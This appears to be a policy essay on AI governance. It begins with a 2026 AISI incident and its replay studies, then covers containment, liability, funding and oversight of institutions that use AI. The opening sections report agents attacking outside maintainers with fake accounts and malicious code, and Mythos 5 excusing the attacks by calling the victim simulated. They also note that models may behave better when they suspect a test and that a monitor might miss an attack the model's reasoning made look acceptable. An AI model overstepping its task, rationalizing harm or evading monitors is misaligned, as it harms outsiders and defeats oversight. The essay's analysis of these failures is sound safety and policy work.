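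AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, but it had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

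AISI had no live monitoring designed for these tests. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI wrote that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It had some warning, since on July 21 it had published a post reporting cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it had shown AISI that agents were looking for ways around the tasks it set.

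By the attribution test, both the model and the set-up were main causes. None of this could have happened without internet access, but using a different model would probably have prevented most of it too. Agents targeted outsiders in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The comparison is rough because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Still, people who blamed Mythos 5 had a much stronger case than those who blamed Claude for the Minab strike.

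### What the replays found

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behavior on October 23. AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), starts from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

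After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, though preparing an attack counted as continuing. With a further section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition might have worked better at the start of the task than in a summary.

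Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers use Claude. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks whether or not their reasoning was sound. The one-sidedness is good evidence of bias, but the explanation about training is a hypothesis, because the researchers lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

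They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among three newer Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 never tried either, but it usually cited practical obstacles rather than harm in its reasoning, so it might try where an attack is easier.

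The improvement in Claude is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The newer Claude models did so much more often. They may have become more careful about strangers, or just better at recognizing this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and their results do not justify more confidence than that.

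In 89% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might therefore behave better on the real internet, but Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated. AISI's researchers sensibly recommend that evaluators take attacks seriously even when a model describes them as simulated.

### Scrutiny of the model and of the test

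Most headlines were about the models. The subheading of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) described them as going "rogue", and Arghire (2026) was headlined *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. The programmer Simon Willison, linking to the institute's own account, instead wrote on his blog that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Reporters also covered the set-up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off safeguards. The Record wrote that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment.

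AISI's published research focused far more on the models than on AISI's own decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues used about 5,500 simulated runs to study the models' behavior. In its public summary of the incident, AISI explained in a few sentences why it had left internet access open for so long. One reason is that researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and change one fact each time, which they cannot do with a managers' meeting.

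AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. AISI made these changes without waiting for an explanation of the model's behavior, which came three weeks later. In the post introducing that explanation, AISI (2026) still insisted that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

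Anthropic also blamed both the model and the people running it. On July 30 it had reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment run by another company had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these incidents and AISI's both to "a failure of operational security" and to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It announced changes to Anthropic's security and alignment work.

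Concern about Mythos 5 therefore did not displace oversight of the institutions testing it. AISI and Anthropic still examined how they ran their tests, and the concern probably made both of them do it faster.

Both organizations were largely investigating themselves, which is more worrying. Each has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR speak to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is giving METR its transcripts and what it calls "relevant access". What that access includes will matter, because the transcripts record what Mythos 5 did, not how staff decided to leave the internet connection on.

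### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On August 18, it had already announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls OpenAI has since adopted.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

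These are deployment-level controls, since they restrict where a model runs, who may use it and when it must stop. The halt system is useful because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in July agents had been targeting outsiders for three days before AISI's alert. Shutting everything down then took less than an hour. Live monitoring might have ended the incident days sooner, a much larger gain than the minutes a faster switch would have saved.

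Using strong models to look for holes in the containment works only if a model that finds a hole reports it. The control therefore partly depends on the alignment it is meant to back up.

Reviews before staff use can also miss a lot. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour round of alignment tests for Claude Mythos Preview before employees could use it in agentic tools, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's own report on the model. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only when employees used the model under monitoring. A longer review might have caught more, but the first weeks of staff use are still in effect another test, and companies should monitor them as closely as they would any other.

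### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argues that a common type of AI policy proposal wrongly treats AI like other products. A company designs and tests a car before selling it, and a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. Korzekwa gives two reasons why this model fails for advanced AI.

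Tests of a finished system may not reveal how it will behave later. Korzekwa's best example is an experiment with simulated organisms that copied themselves. The researcher measured each mutant's rate of copying in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying there, so the fast ones survived. AISI has a similar difficulty testing the newer Claude models, though it has less direct evidence that they behave differently when they suspect a test.

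An AI system can also do harm while its developer is still building or testing it. Even without direct access to the outside world, it might gain that access by exploiting a hardware vulnerability or manipulating someone involved in its development. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent that harm.

The July test supports Korzekwa's conclusion better than his account of how the harm would happen. AISI had given the agents internet access from inside their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in, and they did not break out of it. An ordinary decision to limit that access would have contained them, which is encouraging if evaluators actually make that decision. OpenAI's September incident is closer to what he feared, because a research model gained access that led the company to stop work.

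Korzekwa thought product-safety rules could be valuable alongside other approaches. A test before release would still help protect customers, but it would not protect a software maintainer who has never bought anything from the developer.

### When the builder is also the user

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It blurs the distinction between overseeing an artifact and overseeing its user, because the developer is also the user. A gun manufacturer does not decide whom a stranger shoots, and Palantir did not decide which buildings to attack in Iran. But a company that uses its own model to write code or run experiments trains the model, sets its permissions and decides how closely to monitor it. A law that binds developers, such as California's, therefore also covers the user in this case, though it would not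 cover a police force that used the model.

Some of these models never reach the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of a report the company published in August 2026, describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that Anthropic intended only for internal use. Rules that apply only at product launch would not cover it. Anthropic's report also disclosed that unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Even a perfect test of the model would not have revealed that lapse, because it concerned what the company allowed the agents to do.

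Public authorities have limited power to see what happens inside AI companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development, but adds that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. OpenAI's new controls are also self-imposed, and the company might loosen them under pressure from competitors.

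### What alignment and containment each miss

An agent with no internet access cannot attack a stranger's software project, however badly it reasons. Containment therefore protects outsiders from undiscovered faults in a model. But companies build agents to do work that often requires sending messages, changing code and using the internet. Each permission weakens containment, so the people an agent could affect depend more on its alignment.

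Better alignment would not make up for every mistake by the institution either. In Anthropic's own incidents, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A careful model might have noticed, and Anthropic thinks its models should have reasoned better, but even a well-aligned model can do damage if its operators mislead it about what is real. Alignment with an institution's intentions also does not help when those intentions are bad. An agent that did exactly what Australia's welfare department wanted would have sent out the same false debts as Robodebt.

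The two kinds of protection are also not fully independent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A poorly aligned model can thus weaken the monitoring an institution uses to catch it. Blocking access to outside systems is more robust because it works regardless of the reasons the model gives.

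## Choosing where AI safety work and regulation should act

A company that worries about its AI agents attacking strangers can retrain the model, cut off its internet access or monitor it more closely. Each is a *control point*, a place where somebody can stop or change a harmful use. Legislators and donors have more control points to choose from, including what a company may sell, what an agency may buy and who must approve a use. They can't put equal effort into all of them, so they need a way to compare them.

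### A rough formula

One way to compare them is to multiply three shares:

harm prevented = p × c × (1 − r)

Here p is the share of the harm that passes through the control point, c is the share of that harm that the control catches, and r, which quantifies the substitution test, is the share of the caught harm that happens anyway by other means.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the harm from a certain use of AI involves models covered by a safety rule. The rule stops half of that harm, but users manage to do 40% of what it stops with other models. The rule therefore prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24% of the total harm. Suppose also that 60% of the harm happens in institutions that inspectors could check. Inspectors stop half of that harm, and only 10% of what they stop returns, because a rule on use applies whichever tool the institution picks. Inspection therefore prevents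 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27%. The 80% and the 60% overlap because some harm involves both a covered model and an institution that inspectors could check.

With these numbers, controls on users prevent slightly more harm. But if few other models could do the job, r for the model rule might be 20% instead of 40%, and the rule would prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32% of the harm. The ranking reverses if r for the model rule is below 32.5%, or if inspectors catch 40% of the harm instead of half, since controls on users would then prevent only about 22%. Nobody knows the real inputs this precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing which fact two people disagree about, such as how easily users can find another model, than for ranking the two approaches.

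The formula leaves out cost. Inspecting users prevents slightly more harm in total than regulating models, but if it cost three times as much, it would prevent far less per dollar.

It also leaves out how controls interact. If the two controls in the example worked independently, together they would prevent about 45% of the harm (1 − 0.76 × 0.73). If they never stopped the same harm, they would prevent 51%. If inspectors caught everything the model rule catches, adding the rule to inspection would prevent no further harm.

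The formula's most serious omission is irreversible harm. An appeal that corrects a false debt a year later still does some good, because the government can refund the money. A missile cannot be taken back, so only checks before the launch should count towards c. The formula also adds all harm together, although a control that stops thousands of small errors may be worth less than one that halves the risk of a single permanent disaster.

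### When to regulate the artifact and when to regulate its use

Rules on artifacts work best when a few suppliers serve many users. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could visit them all, whereas the United States alone has thousands of law enforcement agencies. But sometimes the user is easier to find, as with Robodebt, which was run by a single Australian department.

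Deployment-level rules work better than artifact-level rules when users can easily switch products. When Anthropic insisted on its terms, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. A law requiring officers to verify each target would apply no matter whose software they used. An artifact-level rule can work better if it covers every supplier, which is more realistic for huge data centers than for software that anyone can download.

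A rule on how a system is used also depends on someone noticing when it is broken. Robodebt's victims received letters and could complain, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Hardly anyone sees what a person does at home with a downloaded model, so the developer may be the only one able to prevent misuse, and only before releasing the model.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but not always a reason to regulate the artifact. For example, checking a recent satellite image before approving a strike is a deployment-level safeguard that comes before the harm. The case for regulating the artifact is stronger when it acts by itself, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, although rules for an autonomous agent should cover its permissions as well as its behavior.

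The hardest case is a state that would have to enforce a rule against itself. Deployment-level rules are weak here, but the state can also exempt itself from artifact-level rules, as the EU's governments did for military AI. Either kind of rule then needs a court, legislature or inspector that the institution using the technology does not control.

### Rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell studied a related choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Governments can set safety rules in advance, or they can let people decide how careful to be and make them pay for the harm they cause. Shavell identified four things that determine which is better: whether regulators or the people running an activity know more about its risks, whether those people could pay for all the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs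 to administer.

Liability is attractive when a company understands its risks better than any official does, because the company can choose the cheapest precaution that works. But the threat of a lawsuit can be too weak when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The company can lose no more than $10 billion, so its average loss is $100 million. If victims have an even chance of winning in court, that falls to $50 million. A company that looked only at its finances would reject a $60 million precaution that would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm.

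Regulators have the opposite weakness, because they often don't know which precautions are worthwhile. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. In a 1983 working paper, he also wrote that activities already heavily regulated, especially those with serious hazards to health or the environment, "ought to be directly constrained in important ways".

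The argument for using both regulation and lawsuits applies to developers of the most capable models, who know far more about their models than officials do but might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Lawsuits are better suited to harms that are smaller and easier to trace. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). State lawsuits also help when families could not afford to sue.

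Shavell's analysis fits government departments less well. Australia could afford to compensate Robodebt's victims and eventually did, but the money came from taxpayers, not from the officials who had ignored the warnings. When the people who make a decision don't pay for the harm it causes, liability needs support from rules and inspections, even if the institution is rich.

### Where the money, staff and papers go

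AI safety has far more money than it had two years ago, but nobody seems to publish a good breakdown of how that money is split between work on models and work on the institutions that use them.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. These totals exclude its work on AI policy, which has its own team. An updated list of funders on the grant platform Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database shows only $324.3 million in 2025 for its whole AI fund. That is less than the $351 million it reports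 for part of the work, so the share for policy can't be calculated by subtracting one figure from the other.

An earlier version of the list, *AI safety funder bulletin*, also has estimates for the other large donors. They add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, more than three times the total for 2025. Many of the entries are guesses, and some grants may appear twice because one funder gives to another. The list also doesn't separate funding for work on models from funding for work on institutions.

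*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 documented events, reports $24.6 million in grants for technical safety in 2023 and $18.4 million for governance, up from $0.4 million in 2018. It states that its records are incomplete and that some amounts are announced budgets, not money already spent.

Staff are divided in a similar way. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 620 full-time employees at technical AI safety organizations and 489 at non-technical ones. Technical staff made up 56% of the total, down from about 75% in 2022. The figures are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge center, but a commenter from the center thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list. Another commenter argued that the count misses many academics and Chinese institutes.

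Some of the non-technical groups on the list forecast AI progress, campaign to pause it or advise governments on regulating developers, so "non-technical" work isn't always about the users of AI. Auditors, journalists, lawyers and ombudsmen do much of the work of overseeing armies, police forces and welfare departments, but they wouldn't call it AI safety, so counts of the AI safety field don't include them.

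The best evidence that research neglects deployment comes from published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and found 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems such as bias in deployed systems declined. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

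The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, including those that only try to make models better, so it sounds worse than it is. Strauss and colleagues classified only about 16% of the companies' papers as safety research. They found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss papers that used different words. Some of the keywords, such as "sycophancy" and "hallucinations", describe faults in a model, and none of the categories covers policing, welfare or war. The share of papers about how institutions in those areas use AI could be smaller than 4%.

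Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk, for drawing research towards the model. This is a version of the displacement claim, but counting papers can't show what researchers would otherwise have written. A more convincing explanation, also in their paper, is that companies rarely share their records of how people use deployed systems, so outside researchers can test a model much more easily than study its effects. This would also explain why universities, which have less reason to protect a product, do only slightly better than companies.

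Money may not be the main obstacle to correcting the imbalance. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have too few people to find and check projects. If so, funders could pay for more scrutiny of police forces or armies without taking money from alignment, but they would need staff time and would have to hire people who understand those institutions. The post's list of missing projects includes a scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. Both would improve oversight, but the scorecard is about developers, and the auditors would probably examine developers too.

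### Alignment, institutional reform and mixed portfolios

One argument for putting alignment first is that companies train a model once and may then have millions of users, so one improvement can reach them all, including users who would ignore any rule. Alignment also protects outsiders from an agent whose operators meant no harm. Nobody is looking for a substitute in that case, so r should be low. If a very capable system escaped human control, there might be no chance to try again. Coefficient Giving thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and new research groups take time to hire and plan, so money is more useful to them now than later.

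This is a good argument about harm that models cause on their own. It applies much less to harm that people choose or carelessly allow, as at Minab. Better methods also help only if companies adopt them, and a customer who dislikes a cautious model may be able to buy a less cautious one.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the best recent case for giving institutions more attention. It announces STABL, a nonprofit that will study AI's effects on society and what slows them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly and so will set the pace of AI's effects. They criticize AI executives for ignoring those limits, and some of the industry's harshest critics for focusing only on slowing AI down. They also disagree with people who treat existing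 institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

Kapoor and colleagues want a "broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. They emphasize it partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In the formula, that means a high r for any control on particular models. If instead only two or three companies could build the most dangerous systems, and they kept them secure, controls on models would look much better.

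Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspected that the essay was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true. This criticism applies less to the new piece, which takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and proposes to measure how close that is. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But AI is improving so fast that these rejections are weak evidence of how agents will perform next year.

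Their program would not automatically improve oversight of institutions that use AI. Their main example is medicine, where they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. Faster testing would be valuable, but it would help institutions use AI without adding scrutiny of their decisions. An institution can also change too fast, as the Pentagon did with Maven.

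Donors are already funding some kinds of resilience, such as defenses against pandemics and hackers. Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give around $250 million this year to work it describes as AI resilience, though that includes model safety. Donors do not seem to be funding ombudsmen and police oversight boards, even though these bodies might catch another failure like Robodebt.

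The formula gives some support for combining controls on models with controls on users. Suppose the country in the example already has the model rule, which prevents 24% of the harm. Improving the rule so that it catches 60% instead of 50% would prevent another 4.8% of the harm, while introducing controls on users would prevent another 20.5%, if the two work independently. These numbers are invented, but when one kind of control already exists and the other doesn't, introducing the missing one often achieves more than improving the first.

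People can recommend both technical safety work and oversight of institutions without saying which to fund next. The priority should differ from case to case. For AI agents that can attack strangers, it is better containment and alignment, because no rule for ordinary customers would protect the victims. For armies, police forces and welfare departments, it is more often scrutiny of the institution, because they can cause great harm with an old database or simple arithmetic.

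### Ways to oversee the users of AI

Procurement conditions are among the quickest options. A legislature that pays for an AI system can require the agency to test it with the agency's own staff and data, keep records and admit outside auditors. For example, a welfare department might have to show in a pilot that nearly all the debts a system finds are real. Conditions also influence suppliers without a new law on models, because companies want the contract.

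The buyer should not be the only one to set or enforce conditions on purchases. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude than the seller did. Such conditions also don't cover systems that an agency builds itself or receives as a gift, as San Diego's police received their robotic vehicle. A legislature could avoid this gap by applying the same conditions to an agency's use of a system, however the agency got it.

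Records of who approved a use are easy to keep, and they make every other form of oversight work better. For each important decision, the system could log who approved it, what evidence that person saw, how long they looked and which warnings they overrode. If the Israeli army had kept and disclosed such a log, people could check whether an officer spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. Records also make it harder to escape a lawsuit, which strengthens liability in the way Shavell's analysis recommends.

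Strauss and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, which would have to share logs of how their systems operate, along with each model's version and known limitations. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand any data. The researchers compare this to the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions, and they want legal protection for companies that share data honestly. But logs of a model's behavior don't show who decided to act on its advice, so the proposal would also need to include records of who approved those decisions.

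People can game such records. An officer who knows that the software times each review can leave the file open without reading it. A log is also useless if nobody outside the institution may read it, which is likely for military targeting unless a legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance has access.

Independent inquiries would help with both problems. An investigator needs the power to question staff and obtain documents, and a deadline for publishing at least an unclassified summary. Otherwise, an institution can investigate itself and withhold the findings, as the Pentagon has done with Minab. Aviation provides a good model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize the regulator as well.

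AI has nothing comparable yet. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. Such a system would be welcome, but the Pentagon is one of the AI users it should cover.

Private investigators have filled part of the gap. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which has recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several of the field's biggest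 donors would lose heavily if AI companies crashed.

That does not make Redwood's findings suspect, and Coefficient Giving by default donates any shares it receives from investing in AI companies to a malaria charity. But the budget for investigating AI companies should not depend on their share prices. Public money would be a steadier source, as would an industry-wide levy controlled by an independent body. A private group also has to rely on the cooperation of those it investigates, and an army has much less reason to cooperate than OpenAI does.

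Duties on deployers, such as those in the EU's postponed rules, would apply before anything goes wrong. They should also cover simple software like Robodebt's. Lawmakers could require any agency that automatically cuts benefits or demands repayment to confirm the facts with a person first, report its error rate and stop if too many decisions turn out to be wrong. Such duties can burden small organizations, so lawmakers should reserve the strictest for decisions that affect many people or cannot be reversed, and rely more on liability for the rest.

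These measures will do little without people to carry them out. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research center that advises governments on AI, describes expertise and staffing inside government bodies as normally "uncomfortably scarce". Hiring more people would cost little by the standards of AI safety funding. If an investigator costs $250,000 a year, 1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would pay for 40 investigators for a year, which matches the number of people at the Pentagon's main civilian protection center before the cuts.

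Donors can pay for outside watchdogs and train future inspectors, but only a government can give someone the right to open a classified file. Creating an office by law doesn't guarantee its survival, as the cuts to that center show. A legislature that wants an office to last should give it a separate budget, let it report directly to lawmakers and prevent the agency it inspects from reassigning its staff.
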